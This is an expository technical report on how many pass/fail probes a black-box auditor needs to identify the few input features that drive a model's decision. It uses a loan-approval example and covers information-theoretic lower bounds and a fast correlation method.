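# How many pass/fail probes it takes to find the input features behind a model's decision

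## The auditor's problem and its vocabulary

Black-box feature identification is the task of finding which parts of an input decide a model's output without looking inside the model. The person doing this, called the auditor, can only change the input and read the output. The auditor may work for a regulator, a customer or the firm that runs the model. Testing each altered input takes money or time, and the result is often only a yes or a no, so it matters how many altered inputs the auditor needs. Under some assumptions about the model, that number can be worked out fairly exactly.

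### A loan model with a thousand features

Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications, and each application consists of n = 1000 yes/no statements, such as "has a salaried job" or "has kept the same bank account for five years". The decision depends on only k = 5 of them, and the auditor does not know which five.

Each statement is a *feature*, a part of the input that the auditor can vary or remove. (In an audit of free text, the features might be words or sentences.) The five features that drive the decision form the *support*, and the auditor wants to find all five and no others. A *probe* is one altered application and the answer it receives, and m is the number of probes. A *mask* is a probe that keeps some features and removes the rest, usually by replacing them with a blank or neutral value.

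Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) ran loan models of this kind on a smaller scale in *Accept or Deny?*. They had ten language models judge loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States, with 13 to 21 features in each dataset. A bank form holds fewer than a thousand features, but an application with letters and account statements quickly reaches that number if every sentence counts as a feature. Azime and colleagues also found that accuracy and fairness shifted with the format, for instance between a data record and an English sentence with the same facts, so an auditor has to hold the format fixed or treat it as one more feature.

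Some audits test a feature chosen in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models about job, credit and medical-triage cases, and compared profiles that were identical except for the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after statistical correction. This design shows whether and how much the chosen feature matters. The auditor of the loan model has a thousand candidate features and doesn't know which to test, so the task is a search problem.

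The search may also become legally important. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models on real mortgage applications, lists as an open policy question whether a model-generated reason for denial must be traceable to factors in the application. If regulators require this, someone will have to identify those factors.

### One-bit and graded answers

A *one-bit answer* has two possible values, such as pass or fail. When the auditor shows two responses side by side, the two values are "first preferred" and "second preferred". A *graded answer* is a number, such as the probability the model gives to the word "approve". Vohra and Ravikiran used the same profiles to ask for a yes/no decision, a rating from 1 to 5, and a ranking of four candidates, which amounts to a set of pairwise comparisons.

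Graded answers carry more information, but an outsider often cannot get them. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that models available only through an API typically do not provide the full likelihoods that such an analysis needs. A lender's system may return only the decision.

If the loan model writes a letter of advice instead of giving a decision, someone has to mark the letter as favourable or unfavourable. The *judge* is the person or model that turns a response into a one-bit answer. Judges make mistakes and disagree with one another, and their errors end up in the auditor's data.

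### One feature at a time, or many at once

The obvious procedure, testing one feature at a time, can miss some or all of the support. The auditor takes one application, changes a single feature, checks whether the decision flips, and restores the feature before trying the next, so a thousand features take a thousand probes. Suppose the model approves whenever at least three of the five statements in the support are "yes". If the applicant has five yeses, changing any one of them leaves four, so all thousand probes return approvals and the auditor finds none of the five features. If the applicant has exactly three yeses, switching any of those to "no" brings a rejection, but switching either of the other two to "yes" changes nothing, so the auditor finds three features and misses two.

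This happens in practice when parts of the input are redundant. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, questions about long documents in which the needed fact appeared more than once. When they covered the passage that human annotators had marked as the source, between 76% and 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy of the fact, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, testing only the marked passage would have missed that the answer depended on the fact. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and were chosen so that a copy was always present. In a separate sample from one standard benchmark, the researchers found such copies for about a fifth of the questions.

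*Cited but Unused* (2026) reports a similar weakness when the task is to tell whether a claim came from the passages supplied to a model or from the model's memory. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that loses one passage can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory, so the removal has little effect whichever source the claim came from.

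The alternative is to change many features in every probe. The auditor tosses a fair coin for each of the thousand statements, sends the resulting application, and repeats. Under the three-out-of-five rule, probes in which a given support feature is "yes" are approved 11 times in 16 on average, about 69%, and probes in which it is "no" are approved 5 times in 16. For each of the 995 idle features, the rate is one half either way. The auditor needs fewer probes this way because the same answers can be used to test all thousand features. Two widely used explanation tools, LIME and KernelSHAP, take a similar approach. They send random masks and fit a weighted sum of the features to the outputs. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats both as attempts to read a message, the support, through a noisy channel.

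Copies are still a problem with random masks. Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite, a tool that fits a sparse weighted sum to random removals. When a fact had a copy elsewhere, the marked passage received about a third of the score it received when the fact appeared only once, because the score was split among the copies. A tool that keeps only the few highest scores could easily drop every copy.

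### The threshold model and the logistic model

To count probes one needs an assumption about how features produce answers. Mazumdar and Sangwan (2025), in *Exact Recovery of Sparse Binary Vectors from Generalized Linear Measurements*, study two such assumptions, and both start from a score. Write aᵢ = +1 if feature i is "yes" in a probe and aᵢ = −1 if it is "no". Let xᵢ be the weight of feature i, which is zero for every feature outside the support. The score is

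s = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₙaₙ.

In the simplest case, all k features in the support have weight 1. For the loan model, s is then the number of yeses minus the number of noes among the five statements that matter.

The *threshold model* makes the answer the sign of the score plus an error:

y = sign(s + z), where z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ².

Here y = +1 means a pass and y = −1 a fail. With σ² = 0 this is exactly the three-out-of-five rule. The variance σ² covers everything outside the support that affects the answer: randomness in how the model samples its words, errors by the judge, and the small effects of features too weak to count. Its size matters only relative to k. When the auditor sets each feature by coin toss, the five statements give the score a variance of 5, so at σ² = 5 the noise contributes as much variance as the support does. An application with three yeses out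 of five then passes with probability 67%, and one with five yeses with probability 99%. At σ² = 25 these probabilities fall to 58% and 84%.

The *logistic model* gives the chance of a pass directly:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)).

The steepness β sets how sharply the chance of a pass rises with the score, and a small β means a lot of noise. At β = 1, the applications with three and five yeses pass with probability 73% and 99%; at β = 0.1, with 52% and 62%. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows without bound the model approaches the noiseless threshold model. As in the threshold model with noise, a logistic answer is the sign of the score plus a random error, but the error's bell curve has a slightly different shape and a spread proportional to 1/β. In Mazumdar and Sangwan's results, 1/β² therefore takes the place of the threshold model's σ².

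For graded answers the matching assumption drops the sign, and the auditor sees y = s + z itself.

All of this assumes that the effects of features add up. Even the best weighted sum may be a poor fit for a model that approves when either of two income statements is present, or only when two statements agree.

### Why the logarithm of n appears

If the support contains a single feature, an auditor who can ask any yes/no question about its location can find it among 1000 candidates with ten questions, because each question can halve the list and 2^10 = 1024. Doubling the number of candidates would require only one more question. The base-2 logarithm counts these halvings. Finding five features takes about five times as many questions, or somewhat fewer, since the order in which the auditor names them doesn't matter. These low counts depend on sparsity, which means that k is small next to n.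 If any of the thousand features might matter independently of the others, the auditor would have to learn a thousand separate yes/no facts, which takes a thousand answers at one bit each.

Noise increases the number of probes needed, because an answer that is sometimes wrong carries less than one bit of information. For the threshold model, that number is of order (k + σ²) log n, where "of order" means up to a constant factor.

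In this report, log always means the base-2 logarithm, so log 1000 is about 10 and information is measured in bits. ln means the natural logarithm, and ln 1000 is about 6.9. The choice of base changes constant factors but not orders of growth.

Some practical tools already choose their number of probes this way. *RoPE-LIME* (2026), an attribution method for language models, uses a constant times a logarithm, with both settings chosen by experiment according to the number of features. The paper justifies using so few probes by the dependence between features in natural language rather than by sparsity.

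### Limits, fast methods and gaps

The *information limit* is the number of probes below which no method can find the support, however long it runs. Above it, exhaustive search, which compares every possible support with the answers, may succeed, but in the loan example there are about 8 trillion sets of five features and about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. A *fast method* is one whose computing time grows only polynomially with n and k. A *computational gap* is a range of m in which exhaustive search finds the support but no known fast method does.

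Karakaya and Ercetin plotted what looks like such a gap, using graded answers from a simulated model with 12 features and 2 in the support. Exhaustive search began to succeed near their estimate of the information limit. The lasso, a regression that pushes most weights to zero, needed more probes. With 12 features there are only 66 pairs to check, so their experiment compares these two methods but cannot show what fast methods in general can do.

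Views differ on whether fast methods can reach the limit. Mazumdar and Sangwan prove that, for one-bit answers under both the threshold and the logistic model, scoring each feature by its correlation with the answers takes a number of probes of the same order as the limit. Support for the view that fast methods fall short comes from other settings. David Gamarnik and Ilias Zadik conjectured a computational gap for graded answers in 2017, and the question comes up again for decisions that need every feature of the support to be present. A third view is that the auditor must look for features in combinations instead of scoring them one by one. If approval depends on whether two statements agree, each statement alone is "yes" in half of the approvals and half of the rejections, so no feature-by-feature score will detect it. Much of the disagreement is thus about which description fits a given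 model.

### Where the mathematics came from

The oldest strand comes from wartime medicine. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood samples from men called up for US military service and testing the mixture for syphilis. A negative result clears the whole group; after a positive one, the laboratory tests each member. If one man in a hundred is infected, groups of 11 require about 20% as many tests as individual testing. The saving depends on sparsity, shrinking as the disease becomes more common and falling to 1% at a prevalence of 30%. This work grew into the field of group testing, which has had a revival since the Covid-19 pandemic. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing*, survey that revival and the field's links to information theory.

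Compressed sensing, which took shape around 2006 in work by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao and by David Donoho, replaced the mixed blood sample with a weighted sum. It recovers a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of these sums, each of which is a graded answer. In *1-Bit compressive sensing*, Boufounos and Baraniuk (2008) kept only the sign of each sum and showed that one can still recover the list up to its overall scale.

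A few years later, Plan and Vershynin's *Robust 1-bit Compressed Sensing and Sparse Logistic Regression* (2012) made the link to statistics by treating signs and logistic answers as cases of one model. It gave a fast method with a guarantee for both, even when noise flips each answer with probability close to one half. The guarantee assumes probes made of Gaussian random numbers, which is awkward for an auditor who can only switch statements between yes and no. Plan's *Structured-signal recovery from single-bit measurements* adds that when noise is high, keeping only the sign loses almost no information. This is because the size of a graded answer mostly reflects the error when the error is much larger than the score.

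*Support Recovery in One-bit Compressed Sensing with Near-Optimal Measurements and Sublinear Time* (2025) uses ideas from group testing to find the support from signs alone. Its scheme needs on the order of k log k log n measurements, and its computing time is of the same order. Like most of the one-bit literature, it assumes the signs are noiseless. Mazumdar and Sangwan add Gaussian noise before taking the sign and restrict the weights to 0 and 1, which makes their problem close to that of an auditor who wants to know which features matter but gets unreliable answers.

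## The fewest answers any method can work with

### Counting the candidates

In the loan example the support is one of C(1000, 5), or about 8 trillion, possible sets, where C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k features from n. After m one-bit answers the auditor has a string of m passes and fails, and only 2^m different strings exist. Whatever method the auditor uses, it turns each string into one guess. A method that is right for every possible support therefore needs at least as many strings as there are supports:

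2^m ≥ C(n, k), or m ≥ log C(n, k).

For the loan model log C(n, k) is 42.9, so the auditor needs at least 43 answers.

Accepting some risk of error hardly reduces the number of answers needed. If all supports are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one after m answers is at most 2^m / C(n, k). Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013) proved this bound for group testing in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*. With 40 answers the chance is at most 13%, and with 33 it is at most about 0.1%, because the bound halves with each answer removed. The argument relies only on each answer having two possible values, so it applies to any decision rule the loan model might follow.

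Most papers replace log C(n, k) with k log(n/k), which is slightly smaller (38.2 in the example) and easier to handle. The cruder expression k log n, which is 49.8 here, counts each ordering of the five features separately. When k is at most about √n, log(n/k) is at least half of log n, so k log(n/k) and k log n have the same order of growth.

Requiring exactly the right five features accounts for much of the 43-answer minimum. If the auditor accepts a list of five with at most one mistake, each list is acceptable for 4,976 different sets of five features, and the minimum falls to 31 answers. Finding a shortlist of 50 statements that contains at least four of the five could take as few as 16. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) build the same allowance into the bounds for noisy answers in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*.

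The count also assumes that passes and fails are about equally common. Suppose the loan model rejects 95% of the altered applications. The auditor can then predict most answers in advance, and an answer one can predict tells little. The entropy function measures this:

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The binary entropy function gives the uncertainty, in bits, of a pass/fail answer when the probability of a pass is p. It equals 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.29 at p = 0.05, so the auditor of the strict loan model needs at least 150 answers.

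Dividing the bits to learn by the bits per answer gives a lower bound, and in some settings exhaustive search needs barely more answers than that. Niles-Weed and Zadik (2021), in *It was "all" for "nothing"*, studied noiseless yes/no answers when n is very large and k is a vanishing share of it. For Gaussian random probes and a rule that passes half of them, the critical number of answers is k log(n/k). Exhaustive search recovers nearly the whole support with 1% more answers, while with 1% fewer no method does noticeably better than one that ignores the answers. In group testing, where a share q of the tests comes back negative and q is at most one half, the critical number is k log(n/k) / h(q). These results measure success by average squared error, which tolerates a few wrong features.

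### What a noisy answer is worth

Noise lowers the number of bits each answer provides. That number is the *mutual information* between the support and the answer, which is how much seeing the answer reduces the auditor's uncertainty about the support. It also equals how much knowing the support would reduce the auditor's uncertainty about the answer, which is easier to calculate. Before the probe, the answer is uncertain by at most one bit. If the auditor already knew the support, only the uncertainty from noise would remain, so the mutual information is at most one bit minus that uncertainty.

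Take a judge who flips one answer in ten at random. The noise leaves h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so an answer carries at most 0.53 bits and the auditor needs at least 81 answers. If the judge flips three in ten, an answer carries 0.12 bits and the minimum is about 360. (Real judges err less evenly than this.)

In the threshold model, the amount of information lost to noise depends on the score. At σ² = 5, an application with three yeses and two noes has a score of 1 and passes 67% of the time, so its result gives only 0.09 bits. An application with five yeses gives 0.90 bits. But when the auditor sets the statements by coin toss, only 2 applications in 32 have all five statements the same, while 20 in 32 have a score of +1 or −1. The average over all applications is 0.29 bits.

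### From information to a number of probes

To turn bits into a minimum number of probes, one has to know how much information a method needs in order to be right most of the time. *Fano's inequality* answers this. Suppose a method names the wrong support with probability δ. How uncertain can the auditor still be after hearing its guess? One could first ask whether the guess is right, and the reply to that question holds at most h(δ) bits. Only when the guess is wrong, in a share δ of cases, does anything remain to find out, and that is at most log C(n, k) bits. The total is at most

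h(δ) + δ log C(n, k).

For the loan model with δ = 5%, this is 2.4 bits. The auditor started with 42.9 bits of uncertainty, so the answers must have supplied at least 40.5 bits.

For noiseless answers, Fano's inequality gives a much weaker limit than counting. An older bound of this kind, which Aldridge and colleagues quote, caps the chance of success after m answers at m / log C(n, k). With 33 answers, this cap is 77%, while direct counting gives a cap of 0.1%. However, Fano's inequality also applies to noisy answers, whenever one can bound the information in them.

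Two further facts complete the argument. No processing of the answers can add information that was not in them, so the bound covers every method, however long it computes. And m answers together supply at most the sum of what they would supply singly, because the noise in one probe is independent of the noise in the others. If each answer carries at most I bits, the total is at most mI. Mazumdar and Sangwan put these steps together in their general lower bound:

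m ≥ (k log(n/k) / I) × (1 − (h(δ) + δ k log n) / (k log(n/k))).

The second factor accounts for the allowed error, δ. In the loan example it is 0.93 at δ = 5% and 0.98 at δ = 1%, so the minimum number of answers is close to the first factor alone.

What remains is to bound I. Let g be the expected answer to a probe for someone who knows the support, which is the chance of a pass minus the chance of a fail. If g is 0 the answer is a coin toss, and if it is +1 or −1 the answer is certain. The entropy of such an answer is never less than 1 − g², and therefore

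I ≤ the mean of g² over probes and supports.

For instance, a pass probability of 58% gives g² = 0.026, while the exact information is 0.019 bits. The bound somewhat overstates the information the auditor gets, but a square is much easier to average than an entropy.

### The bound for the threshold model

In the threshold model, the size of g for a probe with score s is the area under the standard bell curve between −|s|/σ and |s|/σ. The curve is nowhere higher than 1/√(2π), so this area is at most 2|s| / (σ√(2π)), and

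g² ≤ 2s² / (πσ²).

With coin-toss probes the mean of s² is k. Mazumdar and Sangwan require that it be no more than k for any probes the auditor uses, and so

I ≤ 2k / (πσ²).

Putting this into the general bound, and leaving out the allowance for error, gives

m ≥ k log(n/k) × πσ² / (2k) = (π/2) σ² log(n/k).

When noise dominates, the k in front of the logarithm cancels. A larger support means there is more to learn, but it also makes the score vary more while the noise stays the same, and these two effects offset each other.

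A one-bit answer also never carries more than one bit, so m ≥ k log(n/k) holds at every noise level. Mazumdar and Sangwan round π/2 down to 1 and combine the two bounds. A number at least as large as each of two others is at least as large as their average, which gives

m ≥ ((k + σ²) / 2) × log(n/k).

This gives the lower bound of order (k + σ²) log n. Correlating each feature with the answers succeeds with a number of probes of the same order, which gives the matching upper bound.

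### The logistic model

The same steps work for the logistic model, where g = tanh(βs/2). Mazumdar and Sangwan show that the mean of g² is at most β²k/2 when the probes consist of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The general bound then gives m ≥ (2/β²) log(n/k), and after similar rounding and averaging

m ≥ ((k + 1/β²) / 2) × log(n/k).

This formula is the threshold bound with σ² replaced by 1/β². The two match only up to a constant, because the random error in a logistic answer has variance about 3.3/β². At β = 0.1, the formula gives about 400 answers for the loan model. A direct calculation for coin-toss probes gives 0.0089 bits per answer and a minimum of about 4,800 answers.

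The restriction to Gaussian probes seems to come from the method of proof. Because |tanh u| ≤ |u|, the mean of g² is at most β²/4 times the mean of s². This product is at most β²k/4 for any probes within the strength limit, Gaussian or not. Using this estimate also makes the bound twice as strong.

### Three noise levels in the loan example

The table below gives the minimum number of answers for n = 1000 and k = 5, without the allowance for error. The formula column uses the averaged formula for the threshold model. The next column gives the larger of the two bounds that formula is based on, before any rounding. The last column divides 42.9 bits by the exact average information in an answer to a coin-toss probe.

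| Noise variance σ² | Averaged formula | Larger of the two bounds | Bits per answer | 42.9 bits ÷ bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 38 | 1 | 43 |
| 5 | 38 | 60 | 0.29 | 150 |
| 50 | 210 | 600 | 0.043 | 990 |

In the formula, noise can at most double the sum while σ² is below k. Once σ² exceeds k, the limit grows roughly in proportion to σ². But in the last column, going from no noise to σ² = 5 multiplies the minimum by 3.5, which doesn't change the order of growth but would matter to an auditor who pays for each probe. At σ² = 50, the auditor needs about as many answers as there are features. The last column is the most useful for setting a budget, because every figure in the table is a valid minimum and that column has the largest.

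There is good evidence that the division in the last column lies close to the true limit. In *Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models*, Scarlett and Cevher (2015) found the exact limit for Gaussian probes when k stays fixed and the noise is large compared with the weights. With weights of 1, the limit is πσ² ln n probes. As n grows, exhaustive search finds the whole support with near certainty if it has a few percent more probes than this, and every method almost surely fails with a few percent fewer. For the loan model at σ² = 50, the limit is about 1,085, close to the 990 in the table. The averaged formula is too low by a factor of about 4.4 when noise is heavy. Averaging the two bounds contributes a factor of 2, rounding π/2 down to 1 contributes a factor of 1.6, and replacing the entropy with a square contributes a factor of 1.4.

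For much larger supports, Luneau, Macris and Barbier (2020) found in *Information theoretic limits of learning a sparse rule* that the critical number is again exactly k log(n/k) divided by the information per answer, for both sign and logistic answers. Their proof requires k to grow faster than n^(8/9), which for a thousand features would mean several hundred in the support. Like Niles-Weed and Zadik, they measure average squared error.

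The averaged formula can underestimate the number of answers needed by more than a constant factor when the support is a fixed share of all features. Scarlett and Cevher's 2015 paper covers such a case, with σ² of order n / log n. The formula gives a minimum of order n, but exact recovery takes at least order n√(log n) answers. The loan model's auditor is looking for only five features in a thousand, which is far from this case.

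### What the bounds assume

The noise term depends on the limit on probe strength, which requires the mean of s² to be at most k. If the auditor could make every feature count double, s² would quadruple, with the same effect as cutting σ² to a quarter. Yes/no statements don't allow this, but the auditor can still exceed the limit by accident, by sending probes that are mostly "yes" or mostly "no". If each statement is "yes" with probability 90%, the mean of s² in the loan example is 17.8 instead of 5, and the bound on the information per answer rises in the same proportion. The auditor's actual gain is smaller, because most scores are then high and most answers are passes.

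Mazumdar and Sangwan's lower bounds apply to the average error over all supports of size k, each equally likely. This makes them stronger limits, because they hold even for an auditor who accepts failure on some supports. Identifying every support with one fixed list of probes can take far more tests. Aldridge and colleagues explain that group testing then needs at least order k² tests, or n if that is smaller.

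An auditor with prior knowledge can need fewer answers than the bounds suggest. If the auditor knows that the five features are among 100 statements about income, only 75 million supports remain, and the noiseless minimum falls from 43 answers to 27. *Recovery Guarantees for Posterior Sampling of One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2026) extends the Fano argument to arbitrary prior knowledge about the unknown signal. It replaces the number of supports with a covering number, roughly the number of small regions needed to cover nearly all the probability.

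Mazumdar and Sangwan also assume that the auditor fixes all the probes in advance. Their proof treats the probes as independent of the support, which fails once the auditor chooses a probe based on earlier answers. The counting argument doesn't need this assumption. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (2014) states the k log(n/k) bound for one-bit answers to probes chosen adaptively, and Scarlett and Cevher's guide shows that the noisy bound also holds for adaptive group tests with random flips. An auditor who chooses each probe after seeing the last answer still needs at least 43 probes.

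## The case that a fast method reaches the limit

The bounds so far show how many answers are too few. An auditor also wants to know how many are enough, and whether a computer can find the support from them in reasonable time. Mazumdar and Sangwan prove that, under the threshold model, one of the simplest methods in statistics finds the whole support from order (k + σ²) log n one-bit answers, the same order as the minimum for any method. It is also fast, because it doesn't search through combinations of features.

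### The correlation method

The *correlation method* works in three steps.

1. Send m random probes and record each answer as y = +1 (pass) or y = −1 (fail).
2. For each feature, multiply its value in every probe by the answer to that probe, and add up the m products. Call the result the feature's tally.
3. Report the k features with the highest tallies.

When features are set to +1 or −1, the product of a feature and the answer is +1 if they agree ("yes" with a pass, or "no" with a fail) and −1 if they disagree. The tally is therefore the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements.

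Suppose a loan form has four yes/no statements, and only two affect the decision, "has a salaried job" and "has no missed payments". An application passes if both answers are yes and fails if both are no. If the answers differ, the score is 0 and a little random noise determines the result. An auditor who knows only that two statements matter (k = 2) sends six random applications.

| Probe | Salaried job | Owns a car | No missed payments | Phone contract | Score | Answer |
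|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − | 2 | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | 0 | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | −2 | − |
| 4 | − | + | + | + | 0 | + |
| 5 | + | − | + | + | 2 | + |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | −2 | − |
| **Tally** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | | |

"Salaried job" agrees with the answer in five of the six probes, all but the fourth. "No missed payments" also agrees in five, all but the second. These two have the highest tallies, so the method reports the right pair.

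This result was partly luck. If the noise had turned probe 2 into a fail, "salaried job" and "owns a car" would have tied at 2. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the two features that matter average a tally of 3 and the others average 0, but each tally typically differs from its average by a little over 2, so six probes are too few to separate them reliably.

### Why the features in the support stand out

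More probes help because the tally of a feature in the support grows in proportion to m, while the random variation in all the tallies grows only like √m. The number of probes needed depends on a feature's expected correlation with the answer, which is the average product of the feature's value and the answer.

Mazumdar and Sangwan calculate it for probes in which every feature takes a random value from the standard bell curve instead of +1 or −1. Let T = s + z be the score plus the noise, so that the answer is the sign of T. T is Gaussian with variance k + σ². Each feature in the support contributes 1 to this variance, so for a given T its average value is T / (k + σ²). Multiplying by the sign of T gives |T| / (k + σ²), and the mean of |T| is √(2/π) × √(k + σ²). For a feature in the support, the expected correlation is therefore

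c = √(2/π) / √(k + σ²).

For an idle feature it is zero, because the answer doesn't depend on that feature at all.

In the loan example with a thousand statements, five of them relevant and no noise, c is 0.357. With coin-toss probes it is 0.375, the difference between the approval rate when a relevant statement is set to "yes" (11 in 16) and when it is set to "no" (5 in 16). With more relevant features or more noise, each relevant feature affects the answer less and c moves closer to zero.

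### From one pair of features to all of them

The method fails only if some idle feature has a tally at least as high as some feature in the support. Consider one such pair. The difference between the two tallies is a sum of m independent terms with mean c, so its expected value is mc. For the pair to come out in the wrong order, the sum has to fall short of its expected value by all of mc. A standard inequality for sums of independent terms caps the probability of this at

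2e^(−Amc²),

where A is a fixed number that doesn't depend on n, k or σ².

There are k(n − k) pairs of one relevant and one idle feature. The probability that at least one pair comes out wrong is no more than the sum of the probabilities for the single pairs, a step known as the union bound:

P(failure) ≤ 2k(n − k) e^(−Amc²).

The number of pairs multiplies the risk, but the risk shrinks exponentially with m, so m only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Failure becomes unlikely once m exceeds a constant times (log k + log(n − k)) / c². Since 1/c² = (π/2)(k + σ²), and log k + log(n − k) is less than 2 log n, the method needs

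m of order (k + σ²) log n.

The loan example has 4,975 pairs. With 240 noiseless Gaussian probes, a given pair is misordered in about one in 37,000 audits, so by the union bound, the risk of any error is at most 13%. With 340 probes, the bound falls to 0.4%.

Nearly the same proof works for the logistic model. Mazumdar and Sangwan show that the expected correlation of a relevant feature is at least 1/√(2k + 4/β²) in this model, and the same steps give m of order (k + 1/β²) log n. Their general theorem covers any answer whose expected value depends on the features only through the score, as long as the expected value rises with the score on average and extreme answers are rare.

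The auditor doesn't have to know whether the threshold or the logistic model is right, because the tallies are the same under both and are computed without σ² or β. The auditor needs an estimate of the noise only to decide how many probes to send.

### Computing time

Computing the tallies takes nm multiplications, and sorting them takes on the order of n log n steps. With m of order (k + σ²) log n, the total is of order (k + σ²) n log n. For the loan model with 240 probes, the method does 240,000 multiplications and sorts a thousand numbers, which takes a laptop well under a second. Exhaustive search would have to compare about 8 trillion sets with the answers.

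A method that looks at every feature in every probe takes nm steps just to read the data, so it could hardly be faster. In practice, an auditor would spend nearly all the time waiting for the model's answers, but can request them all at once because no probe depends on an earlier answer.

### How close the method comes to the limit

Mazumdar and Sangwan conclude that fast methods can match exhaustive search when answers are one-bit or logistic. The match is in order of growth, since their lower bound is ((k + σ²)/2) log(n/k) and their upper bound is C(k + σ²) log n, with an unspecified constant C.

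The difference between log n and log(n/k) matters only when the support is very large. According to *Sparse Classification* (2017), when the support is a fixed share of all features, nobody had proved whether exact recovery was possible with between order n√(log n) and order n log n probes.

The constant matters more to the auditor of the loan model. The figures below estimate it with a Gaussian approximation and are not published results. Without noise, an idle feature's tally has mean 0 and standard deviation √m, and the highest tally among the 995 idle features is usually near 3.2√m. A relevant feature's tally has mean 0.357m and standard deviation 0.93√m. For all five relevant features to beat the highest idle one with 95% probability, their mean tally must be about 5.5√m. Setting 0.357m equal to this gives m ≈ 240.

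The table repeats the calculation for three noise levels and for coin-toss probes. The last column shows the minimum number of probes, found earlier by dividing 42.9 bits by the information per answer.

| Noise variance σ² | Expected correlation c | Gaussian probes for 95% success | Coin-toss probes for 95% success | Minimum for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 240 | 220 | 43 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 500 | 480 | 150 |
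| 50 | 0.11 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 990 |

For the logistic model at β = 0.1, the method needs about 13,300 probes, against a minimum of 4,800.

A formula based on the typical size of the highest and lowest tallies gives a similar result and shows how the number grows:

m ≈ π(k + σ²) × (√ln(n − k) + √ln k)².

For the noiseless loan model, this is 238 probes. Doubling the number of statements to 2,000 adds only about 16, and a form with a million statements would need about 390.

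Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, proved a bound with an explicit constant for the same method applied to graded answers. With equal weights, their condition is m > 8(k + σ²) ln(n − k), or about 276 probes for the noiseless loan model. Keeping only the sign of each answer lowers the expected correlation relative to the random variation, so the method needs π/2 times as many probes, about 430. This is more than 240 mainly because their constant of 8 must also cover supports as large as half of all features. In their simulations, with 100 features, up to 20 in the support and 1,000 trials per setting, the bound matched the point at which the success rate dropped below about 99.5%.

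Without noise, most of the gap between 240 and 43 probes comes from requiring a fast method. Exhaustive search would need about 56 Gaussian probes for the same 95% success rate. A wrong support that shares four features with the right one predicts a different answer in about one probe in five, and supports that share fewer features differ more often. After 56 probes, the chance that any of the 8 trillion wrong supports still fits every answer is about 4%. By the Gaussian approximation, the correlation method succeeds about half the time with 145 probes. Between 56 and 145 probes, an auditor with unlimited computing time would usually succeed where the correlation method usually fails. A better fast method could narrow the gap between 56 and 240, but the order of growth would stay the same.

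The fast method comes much closer to the limit when the noise is heavy. For a fixed k and a very large n, the formula above approaches π(k + σ²) ln n. Scarlett and Cevher's exact limit for heavy noise is πσ² ln n, and the two are nearly equal once σ² is much larger than k. Every answer is then close to a coin toss, and the likelihood of a proposed support depends almost entirely on the sum of its features' tallies, so exhaustive search would pick nearly the same features as the correlation method. At σ² = 50, exhaustive search would save roughly a tenth of the 2,800 probes. Most of the gap between 2,800 and 990 therefore comes from requiring 95% certainty about all five features, and more computing would not remove that part.

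### Where the method came from

Before the question about supports arose, Servedio analysed the same tallies in *On PAC Learning Using Winnow, Perceptron, and a Perceptron-Like Algorithm* (1999) as a way to learn a rule that predicts new answers. His algorithm, AVERAGE, multiplies each example by its label and takes the mean. He proved that this mean points in the right direction even when some labels are wrong, as long as errors become no more frequent with distance from the boundary between pass and fail. The threshold and logistic models both have this kind of noise.

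Servedio also compared AVERAGE with the Perceptron, a classic algorithm that adjusts its rule only after a wrong prediction. On noisy labels the Perceptron improved at first and then got worse, while AVERAGE kept improving. He suggests this may be because a fairly accurate Perceptron makes most of its adjustments in response to mislabelled examples. His guarantee requires a number of examples roughly proportional to n, because it doesn't assume that only a few features matter.

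Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014), in *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints*, added sparsity by computing the same average and keeping only its k largest entries. Their analysis covers answers that depend on the score in an unknown way, but the method fails if a high score and an equally low score lead to the same answer. A model that rejects both very weak and suspiciously perfect applications could come close to this.

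Their results bound the distance between the estimated and the true weights, with both lists scaled to length 1. For noiseless one-bit answers, this distance after m probes is at most of order √(k log(2n/k) / m), so order k log(2n/k) probes are enough for a good approximation. Exact recovery takes order k² log(2n/k) probes, as Mazumdar and Sangwan point out, because two supports that differ in a single feature are only √(2/k) apart and the error must be smaller than that. The extra factor of k arises because the distance adds up the errors in all the weights, and this total must be smaller than the effect of one feature. Mazumdar and Sangwan avoid this factor by comparing tallies one pair at a time.

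Order k log n probes were already known to be enough when the answers are noiseless. Plan and Vershynin credit earlier work with a practical method that finds the support from that many fixed probes when all the weights lie between two constants. Mazumdar and Sangwan add the exact role of noise and a lower bound of the same form.

### What the guarantee assumes

The current proof requires all the weights in the support to be equal. *Price of Quality* (2026), which studies graded answers and unlimited computing time, notes that results for equal weights also hold when every weight is at least 1, because a stronger feature is no harder to detect. This argument doesn't apply to the correlation method, because one very heavy feature makes the score vary more and so lowers the correlation of all the others.

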